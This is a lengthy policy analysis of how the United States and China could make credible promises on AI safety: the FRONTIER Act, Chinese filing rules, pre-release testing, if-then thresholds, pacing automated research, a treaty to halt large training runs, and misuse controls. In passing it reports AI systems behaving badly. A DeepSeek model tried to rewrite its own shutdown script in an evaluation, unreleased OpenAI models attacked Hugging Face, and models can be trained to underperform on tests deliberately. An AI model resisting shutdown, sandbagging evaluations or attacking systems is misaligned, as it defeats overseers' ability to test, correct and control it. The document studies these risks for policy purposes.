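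Congress is considering broader powers in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place more duties on larger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Defying such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

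A law like this would let the US government promise much more than it can now, because it would cover work inside companies, which export controls miss. It would still be a weak basis for a long pause, because an emergency order would expire after 90 days and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that catastrophe was imminent. The bill also excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little to ease Chinese fears about the US government's own use of AI.

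Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to slow down or shut down. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that developers offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing.

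The two bills also show how unsettled the state laws are. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under a revised summary in November, states could keep laws stricter than the federal one, but the sponsors had not published matching bill text by the end of the month.

### What Beijing can require

China already controls which AI services reach its public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the filing system run by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI. Developers of large language models must also pass security assessments. On paper, these requirements are stronger than anything in American federal law because companies cannot opt out.

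But the system grew out of information control. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies and laboratories that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore develop a dangerous model solely for its own research without ever submitting it for clearance.

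China's official guidance now addresses more of the risks that worry both countries. A national standards committee and China's cyber emergency centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and introduces risk grades. The framework gives American negotiators a Chinese text to work from, but it is guidance and does not create an agency to test models.

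In early November 2026, Chinese officials announced plans for AI legislation and for safety standards covering systems from development to deployment. The legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Rules that cover development could close the gap for models that are never released to the public. But the reports gave no timetable, and how much the law supports a safety assurance will depend on who enforces it.

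### Who could negotiate and follow through

Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the people with the power to act on the results.

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience evaluating models, but it cannot stop a release, and the leading companies give it access voluntarily. Its position is also insecure. The White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, although it published results on Chinese models the following month. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The Treasury is largely responsible for the talks with China, but its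 secretary has only a small staff for the subject.

China has capable researchers but no agency that combines technical skill with authority over advanced models. China's closest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, some of which test models, but the association itself does not. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks, but it cannot direct the CAC, the planning agency or the army. An American delegation could agree on a testing threshold with Chinese diplomats and then find that nobody on the Chinese side had the power to apply it.

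Diplomats and White House staff ran the American side of the 2024 Geneva talks, and the channel did not survive the change of president. Asia Society blames the lack of technical institutions behind the talks. A new administration might have dropped the talks even with such institutions in place, but it would have lost the officials' ongoing joint work by doing so. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting. Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society published its analysis. Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least a year or two.

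### Four forms of promise

A government that has the power to keep a promise must still choose what form the promise takes. The table compares four forms under American law and practice.

| Form | Needed to make it | Needed to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's statement | The president's word | The president's word, or simply inaction | The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions |
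| Executive agreement | The president's approval, sometimes with authority from Congress | Usually the president's decision | The Paris climate agreement, which the US joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or enough votes to override a veto | The same again | The FRONTIER Act, if it passes |
| Ratified treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president, usually after a notice period | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the US left in 2002 |

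A treaty is the hardest to make, but a president can undo it more easily than a statute. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. President George W. Bush later left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by giving six months' notice. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals by law, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A president might dispute Congress's power to impose that restriction.

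Executive action on AI has already proved short-lived. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Four months later, his administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights under export controls. That rule might have given the Commerce Department a firmer basis for its action against Anthropic.

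A statute reduces the type shift problem but does not remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that the next president will want to abandon a promise, and a 30% chance that Congress would then agree to repeal a statute containing it. A promise that rests on the president alone has a 60% chance of surviving, and one written into a statute has an 88% chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.3). The second figure is too high if a hostile president can leave the law in place but stop enforcing it.

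The ranking means less in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature that passes laws and approves treaties. Beijing changed its position on Hong Kong despite a registered treaty, the 1984 declaration with Britain on the territory's future. In 2017 China's foreign ministry called the declaration a historical document without practical significance.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The standard example of a broken American promise is the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019.

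The case shows that an American president can abandon a predecessor's promise even when the other side is keeping its own. This was legally easy. The State Department had told Congress in 2015 that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement, so it is closest to the first row of the table.

Even a treaty with Iran might not have survived, since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President Barack Obama could not have obtained one anyway. Ratification needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part, and 58 senators voted in September 2015 to advance a resolution against the Iran nuclear deal. A future president who wants an AI agreement with China may also have to choose between a legally weaker agreement and none.

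Iran also knew the risk. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned its leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran accepted the deal anyway, and the main sanctions relief began in January 2016, more than two years before Trump withdrew. A rival may accept a promise it expects to be fragile if the benefits come early and it can resume its own activities when the promise fails.

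An AI agreement looks harder to make credible than the Iran nuclear deal, for two reasons. Trump announced his withdrawal from that deal on television, whereas a government could quietly stop enforcing limits on its AI companies. And although Iran could resume enrichment, a country that had slowed its AI development for three years might never catch up.

Many American politicians believed the United States would gain by leaving the Iran deal, because its sanctions relief helped an adversary. An AI safety promise about a shared danger, such as biological weapons, could be easier to keep because it protects Americans too. The Iran precedent is more worrying for a promise not to exploit a lead in AI.

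### Whether one-party rule helps

China might find it easier to keep a promise but harder to convince anyone that it had. No opposition party can block its laws, and no independent court will overturn an order to a company. But if Beijing publicly told its companies to halt a dangerous project and privately told them to continue, no opposition party or free press would expose the deception. In the United States, by contrast, Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's confidential letter to Anthropic within four days.

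Beijing has less control than the first half of this argument implies. China's agencies have overlapping mandates and compete for influence, and companies do not always cooperate. Asia Society notes that the National Data Administration reportedly met resistance when it began to take stock of the data held by large technology firms. An order to reveal or stop valuable AI research could meet more resistance.

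The second half is right about China's secrecy, but a rival does not need to see the order if it can check what the companies do. If American inspectors could verify what Chinese data centres were running, Beijing's private instructions to the companies would matter much less. The same applies to the United States, where the test for covered models is classified and the framework is unpublished.

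Inspection can show only what is happening now, so each side would still have to judge how long the other's promise would last. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, and a leader who stays for decades may change policy less often than a series of American presidents would. But little at home would stop that leader from reversing policy overnight. In the United States, repealing a statute takes public votes in both houses, which would usually give China weeks or months of warning. An agreement could give the United States some warning too by stationing foreign inspectors at Chinese data centres, since Beijing would have to obstruct or expel them before it could openly break its promise there.

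## Promises about testing, pace and human control

The promises that the United States and China have made or might make about AI accidents range in strictness from a single sentence about nuclear weapons to a treaty that would stop both countries from training new frontier models (those at least as capable as today's best).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement affirms a need but commits neither country to act on it. A firmer version might read: "Neither state will let an AI system launch a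 nuclear weapon unless an authorised person has decided to use it."

A government has good reason to keep a promise of human control over nuclear launches, whatever its rival does. Leaders who let software decide would risk a malfunction starting a nuclear war, and they would give up personal control of their most powerful weapons. Breaking the promise would mainly let a state launch faster. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want retaliation to be automatic. But an automatic system deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, so a state that built one for deterrence would have reason to reveal that it had broken the promise.

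The promise is almost impossible to check, because foreign inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of nuclear command, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. A rival can still believe it, because a sensible government would do most of what it requires anyway, but that also means the promise probably changes little.

A promise that a human will make any launch decision also leaves a large gap, because it doesn't cover the advice leaders receive. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends retaliation, and a president has six minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision and the state has kept its promise. The two states would need a further promise, for example that neither will act on an AI system's warning until a separate sensor confirms it.

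Presidents Trump and Xi may have made a broader promise in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a ship's automatic missile defences, while the second would leave out most of the tasks armed forces want to automate.

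China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither version. It mentions only Xi's own remark that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Neither can show that the other has broken the understanding until both publish the same text.

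A promise about all military decisions would also be harder to keep. A drone that must wait for a person's approval may lose to one that does not, so an army that kept humans involved while its enemy did not could lose battles. A state that keeps the nuclear promise faces no comparable disadvantage.

### Testing before release

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI Dialogue, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes as a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

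An agreement to share methods does not oblige anyone to use them. A promise to test might read: "Neither state will allow the release of a frontier model until a government body has tested whether the model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether it tries to escape human control." Trump has shown little interest in such a promise. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

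Testing its own models protects a country even if its rival tests nothing. American tests would not protect Americans from an untested Chinese model, but dropping them would add the danger of untested American models. A country that broke its promise to test would gain only a few weeks if the tests took no longer than the 30 days allowed under the voluntary American framework.

A promise to test AI models only before release leaves out models that developers use internally. It would not have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which were unreleased. A better promise would require tests before a developer uses a model internally for long unsupervised tasks. This would be harder to check, because a rival can see when a company launches a product but not when its engineers start using a new model.

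Sharing test methods also carries risks. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions and answers that would help someone make one. A developer that has the questions in advance can also train its model to fail them on purpose. The two governments could more safely start by sharing procedures, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, and how testers look for deliberate underperformance.

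### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what a developer must do if its model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. Testing alone does not settle how to respond to a dangerous model. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines that include such commitments for AI systems that carry out AI research.

The idea of pausing AI development when tests find dangerous capabilities began with companies. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes such a scheme for developers, cites a survey of 51 experts. In it, 98% agreed that laboratories trying to build AGI should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The near-unanimity on pausing is less impressive than it looks, because experts could agree with that statement while disagreeing about what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

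A usable promise would have to settle that point. For example, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. A promise based on that test might read: "If a model completes this attack in at least five of ten attempts, its developer will not publish its weights and will give access only to vetted users." With only ten attempts, chance has a large effect on the result. A model that succeeds half the time would complete fewer than five of ten about 38% of the time. If its developer could run the whole test three times and report only the lowest score, that score would fall below the threshold about 76% of the time. The agreement would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and require developers to report all of them.

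Thresholds can help people with different expectations agree. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own research loses nothing by accepting strict rules that apply only if it does, while someone who expects it soon gets protection. IFP makes this argument about American policy, and it applies equally to negotiations with China.

Most countries have little experience with rules of this kind, so negotiators would find few national rules to copy for the most severe harms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that prohibitions in these jurisdictions mostly concern how people use AI, whereas the international debate on "red lines" is largely about what a model can do. That debate has converged on six subjects, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

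A state may still gain from keeping an if-then promise after its rival has broken its own, depending on the step the promise requires. It gains if the step is to guard a dangerous model's weights and screen the model's users, because thieves and terrorists could otherwise use the model against it. If the step is to stop development, the state loses ground every month that its rival continues.

The promise is also weaker because a threshold doesn't restrict a government until a model reaches it, so a government may accept one that it would later refuse to honour. This is a milder form of the power shift problem. If the threshold is the ability to automate AI research, a state would have to stop at the point where continuing might increase its power most. A rival would have to check the test scores, whether the state had tested its most capable model, and whether the safeguards were in place.

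### Pacing automated research

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on thezvi's blog, reproduces much of the text. The signatories warn that AI progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

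The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks for the ability to slow development, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagree. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but its statement, which thezvi also reproduces, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July attack had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some politicians want companies to act sooner. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate and said joint pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

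IFP found the letter's reasoning thin. The letter does not justify its claim that companies are close to automating AI research, though IFP finds some support for it elsewhere. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. The research organisation METR estimates that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less clear that automation has sped up progress. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

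IFP's other complaint is that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposes a definition with two parts:

1. Specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them after careful analysis.
2. If someone crosses a threshold, encourage developers to move computing power and staff away from that research. They should go either to spreading existing AI capabilities through the economy or to research that would make further automation safer.

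Pacing in this sense could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. Cyber capabilities jumped when Anthropic released Mythos, and IFP wants to prevent jumps of that size from happening every day. It thinks governments should prepare for such limits, but that current conditions do not justify imposing them.

IFP's definition describes domestic policy. A promise between states would need a numerical limit, such as "Once models can do research task *X* without help, neither state will allow a frontier developer to spend more than 20% of its compute on automated AI research." A state that kept this promise would be less likely to lose control of its own systems, but it would lose part of its lead if the other cheated. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and halves its pace for a year while China secretly continues at full speed. The United States makes six months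 of progress and China makes twelve, so the lead shrinks to two months. The more Chinese progress depends on copying American models, the smaller the loss would be.

Compliance would be hard for outsiders to verify. AI agents use inference, the running of finished models, both to do research and to serve customers. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre was doing only inference would still not know whether the agents were answering customers' questions or developing new models, so a cheater could continue its research by reporting it as customer service.

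### Halting large training runs

Depending on how strict it is, a limit on training can slow progress or stop it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that either would need verification. The most detailed proposal for stopping comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each party would promise not to build it or allow anyone in its territory to do so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the treaty also limits the steps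 towards it.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training on a small scale | Up to 10²² operations | No report needed |
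| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban on new training starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train it again. People could keep using existing models. The treaty limits further training separately because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main threshold by mid-2025, and many of those models have published weights that no treaty could recall.

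The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just below the limit therefore could not secretly train a forbidden model in any reasonable time without linking many such clusters. Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would update every 90 days. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto.

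Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start, more than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that a cap on computing power would not by itself pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. To enforce it, governments would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills.

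A state that halted alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another developer might catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the treaty's members put pressure on outsiders, starting with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt an outsider's project.

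How much a state expects to gain by cheating depends on what its leaders believe. If they think superintelligence would kill everyone, including them, they have nothing to gain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. That risk might persuade governments to sign an agreement, but it would not be enough to keep them from cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that is sure of winning is deterred by a 10% risk only if it values winning less than 1.11 times as much as the agreement. Only the prospect of getting caught in time would deter a government that values winning more than that.

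That prospect may worsen the longer a halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a state that broke out in secret would get ahead faster, even if neither side had improved its models. If each state's compute doubled every year, a secret project that needed a year of computing in 2035 would need 11 days in 2040. Monitoring that was fast enough in 2035 could therefore be far too slow by 2040. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving AI chips in existence shortens the warning time. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more, but they chose a milder treaty so that people could keep using today's AI.

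The parties would also have to agree on when the halt ends. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, quoted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would keep the ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe. States could dispute whether either condition had been met. For example, a state that was ready to restart could claim there was scientific consensus, while a rival that was behind could deny it.

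### Modest promises or a halt

Supporters of modest promises can point out that governments could start keeping them now. Biden and Xi needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and Trump resists even new guardrails, so a treaty that halts frontier AI development is a long way off. Modest steps also do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. IFP favours measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research, and warns that slowing frontier development could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It also worries that a crisis could push politicians into crude bans, such as one on new data centres, if nobody has prepared anything better. Scher and colleagues partly agree about starting with modest steps, since their plan begins with transparency and confidence-building and reaches the full treaty in stages.

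They disagree about how long governments can wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a developer may discover that a model has crossed a threshold only after training it. By then someone could have stolen or copied the weights, and governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Chips also become harder to find as they spread further every year. A limit on training applies before the dangerous model exists, and it uses a quantity that inspectors can count. Arms control has precedents for such limits. The United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, and the naval treaty of 1922 made its members scrap dozens of large warships.

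Scher and colleagues' 2025 argument for stopping early has become harder to apply. They designed their treaty to take effect before dangerous models existed, and the July 2026 attack suggests that some now do. A ban on new training would leave those models in place, so by the proposal's logic governments might now need the more invasive controls on inference that they designed the treaty to avoid.

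Critics of a halt also object that it would give governments the power to track chips, approve training runs and question researchers, which an authoritarian government could misuse. Scher and colleagues concede this risk but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Their reply works only if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. If it is decades away, governments would have these powers long before the danger that justifies them.

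Another dispute is about who would do the safety research. IFP's version of pacing would put more resources into this research while AI keeps improving, and AI might do much of the work. In one experiment that IFP cites, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this approach can be trusted with the hardest problems, because early systems might be unable to solve them and more capable ones might not be trying to help. One experiment on a problem with a measurable score is weak evidence of whether AI could make a superintelligence safe, where a mistake might be impossible to detect or correct.

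The modest promises are the most credible ones for a government to offer a rival today. They cover things that a cautious state would do anyway, so they can still work with weak inspection and some cheating. A halt would do far more to prevent a catastrophe if everyone kept it, but each state would have the most to gain from breaking it, and it would need the most intrusive inspection. Some preparations would help with either approach. For example, a trusted register of large chip clusters would help to enforce both a limit on automated research and a ban on large training runs.

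| Promise | Possible wording | Worth keeping if the rival cheats? | What a cheater gains | What a rival must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No AI system launches one without a human decision | Yes | Faster retaliation | Nuclear command software and procedures |
| Testing | No frontier model comes into use before a government body tests it | Yes, in most cases | A few weeks | Whether the tests were honest and covered the strongest models |
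| If-then thresholds | If a model can do *X*, its developer takes step *Y* | Yes if *Y* is a safeguard, probably not if it is a pause | Unrestricted use of a dangerous ability | All test scores, and whether *Y* happened |
| Pacing | Past a threshold, automated AI research gets at most a set share of compute | Partly, since accidents become less likely but the lead shrinks | Months of relative progress | What AI agents in data centres are working on |
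| Halt | No training above 10²⁴ operations | No, beyond a short delay | Possibly a decisive lead, possibly a catastrophe | Large chip clusters, training runs and research |

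## Promises to prevent misuse

Misuse, unlike an accident, involves someone who intends the harm. Both governments want to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI as a weapon, but neither will readily restrain its own hackers and spies, because it orders their operations and expects to gain from them.

Outsiders can't always tell a state's attacks from private ones. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. According to its report *Redline Drawn* (2016), such groups included military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it was often unclear how far the state directed them. A government could carry out an AI-assisted attack and blame criminals, or tolerate criminals whose targets suit it. A promise about private misuse would therefore also have to forbid governments from paying, equipping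 or knowingly sheltering the people who commit it.

### Why a promise not to spy is hard to believe

A state that breaks a promise not to spy has almost nothing to fear except the penalty, because stolen files harm only the victim. To impose a penalty, the victim must notice the intrusion, trace it to a government and show that the government broke its promise. If each step succeeds half the time, the victim completes all three for one intrusion in eight, so the penalty would have to be more than eight times the gain to deter spying.

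The United States and China have tried one narrow promise of this kind. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to review the answers at twice-yearly talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The promise still allowed spying for national security, and it required little of Washington, since Obama said in the same announcement, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) points out that neither leader explained how to distinguish commercial spying from security spying.

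Chinese hacking did fall, from 60 network break-ins in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to FireEye figures cited in Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributes it to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014 and was reportedly preparing sanctions just before the summit. Some hackers may also have become stealthier or moved to other targets. Segal cites a report that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

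Whether China kept its word is disputed. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group entered an American software company's network in 2012 and returned in 2014 to package files about navigation projects. It came back in early 2016 and viewed files on the same project without copying them. Navigation technology has commercial and military uses, and FireEye says it cannot classify such cases without seeing who uses the data.

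*Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, found little evidence of blatant violations but suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged operations that Beijing could more easily deny. According to Asia Times, a US government trade report that year concluded that China had broken the agreement. Washington was imposing tariffs on China at the time, so it had a reason to judge harshly.

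The promise still had some value. The G20 group of large economies adopted the same rule within two months, and a hotline between the two countries' security ministries was working by August 2016. But the promise banned hacking for only one purpose, which the United States said it did not pursue. A promise not to use AI in cyber operations at all would require both states to give up something they value. It would also be harder to check, because an AI system that looks for software flaws does much the same work whether its owner plans to fix them or exploit them.

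A narrower promise might be more believable if breaking it would endanger the state that made it. For example, both states could promise not to release AI agents that copy themselves across networks without human control. Such an agent could spread back to its owner's hospitals and banks, so each state has some reason to keep the promise. Biological weapons endanger their owners in a similar way, and both countries have renounced them in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But self-interest doesn't always deter a government that thinks it can control the danger. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which has no inspection system.

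### Promises about private actors

Rival states' promises are more believable when they are about stopping private individuals from misusing AI, because both states lose if terrorists succeed. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| Subject | Possible wording | What a rival could observe | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on public models | No company will offer a frontier model that helps the public make biological weapons or attack networks | The model's answers to test requests | Dangerous help more often than an agreed rate |
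| Customer checks | Only identified, vetted users will get a model with fewer safeguards | Whether a tester with a false identity gets access | Access without the agreed checks |
| DNA screening | No company will ship DNA from listed pathogens before checking the order and the buyer | Whether companies fill disguised test orders | Leaving a company that ships without checks unpunished |
| Open-weight release | Nobody will publish the weights of a model that can do *X* | Every release, and the model itself | Publication of a model that can do *X* |
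| Weight security | Developers will protect frontier weights to an agreed standard | Very little without inspection | Falling below the standard, even if nobody steals anything |

A rival can test the safeguards on a public model by opening an account, but it may mainly be testing filters that the company runs on its own servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them. That behaviour concerns loss of control, but tests of filters against misuse are weak evidence for the same reason, since a company can loosen the filters overnight or tighten them for accounts it suspects belong to testers. A promise to prevent misuse also needs an agreed failure rate, because no safeguard works every time and a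 standard of zero failures would put both countries in breach immediately.

Customer checks would let companies give security firms and laboratories abilities that they withhold from everyone else. In June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, which suggests that even a leading developer lacked the records that strict checks need. Strict checks could also shut out the rival's testers, so an agreement would have to reserve accounts for them. A looser US proposal, described in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), would ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Unless the two governments define this policing, neither could show that the other's laboratories had failed to do it.

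Screening DNA orders works at a later stage. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a computer file needs the physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying. This works whichever AI model the buyer used, even an open-weight model with no safeguards left. But in August 2026 IFP was still urging Congress to make screening compulsory, so the US government could not yet promise that every American company screens its orders.

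A buyer could also evade screening by splitting an order among several companies. IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes, and a new design might not resemble anything on the screening list. A rival could place test orders to learn how often such orders get through, but the two governments would have to agree on the tests in advance. Otherwise, the discovery of a Chinese agent ordering smallpox fragments in Boston could cause the kind of crisis the promise is supposed to prevent.

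### Open-weight models

A limit on open-weight release is the easiest of these promises to monitor, but nobody can undo a breach. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. American officials could then download and test them. If they had found that the model broke an agreement, they could have penalised China, but neither government could have recalled the copies. To prevent the harm, a rival would need to see test results before the weights were published.

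Safeguards offer little protection once a company releases a model's weights. The company's filters don't come with the weights, and a few hundred more training steps (small adjustments to the weights) can usually remove the model's refusals. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can help only at certain points.

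A ban would lose the benefits of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits them with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. Hospitals and companies can run them without sharing sensitive data, and security teams can use them to defend their own networks. Openness also spreads power more widely, since a company or government can't cut users off from a model they already hold, as foreigners were cut off from Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

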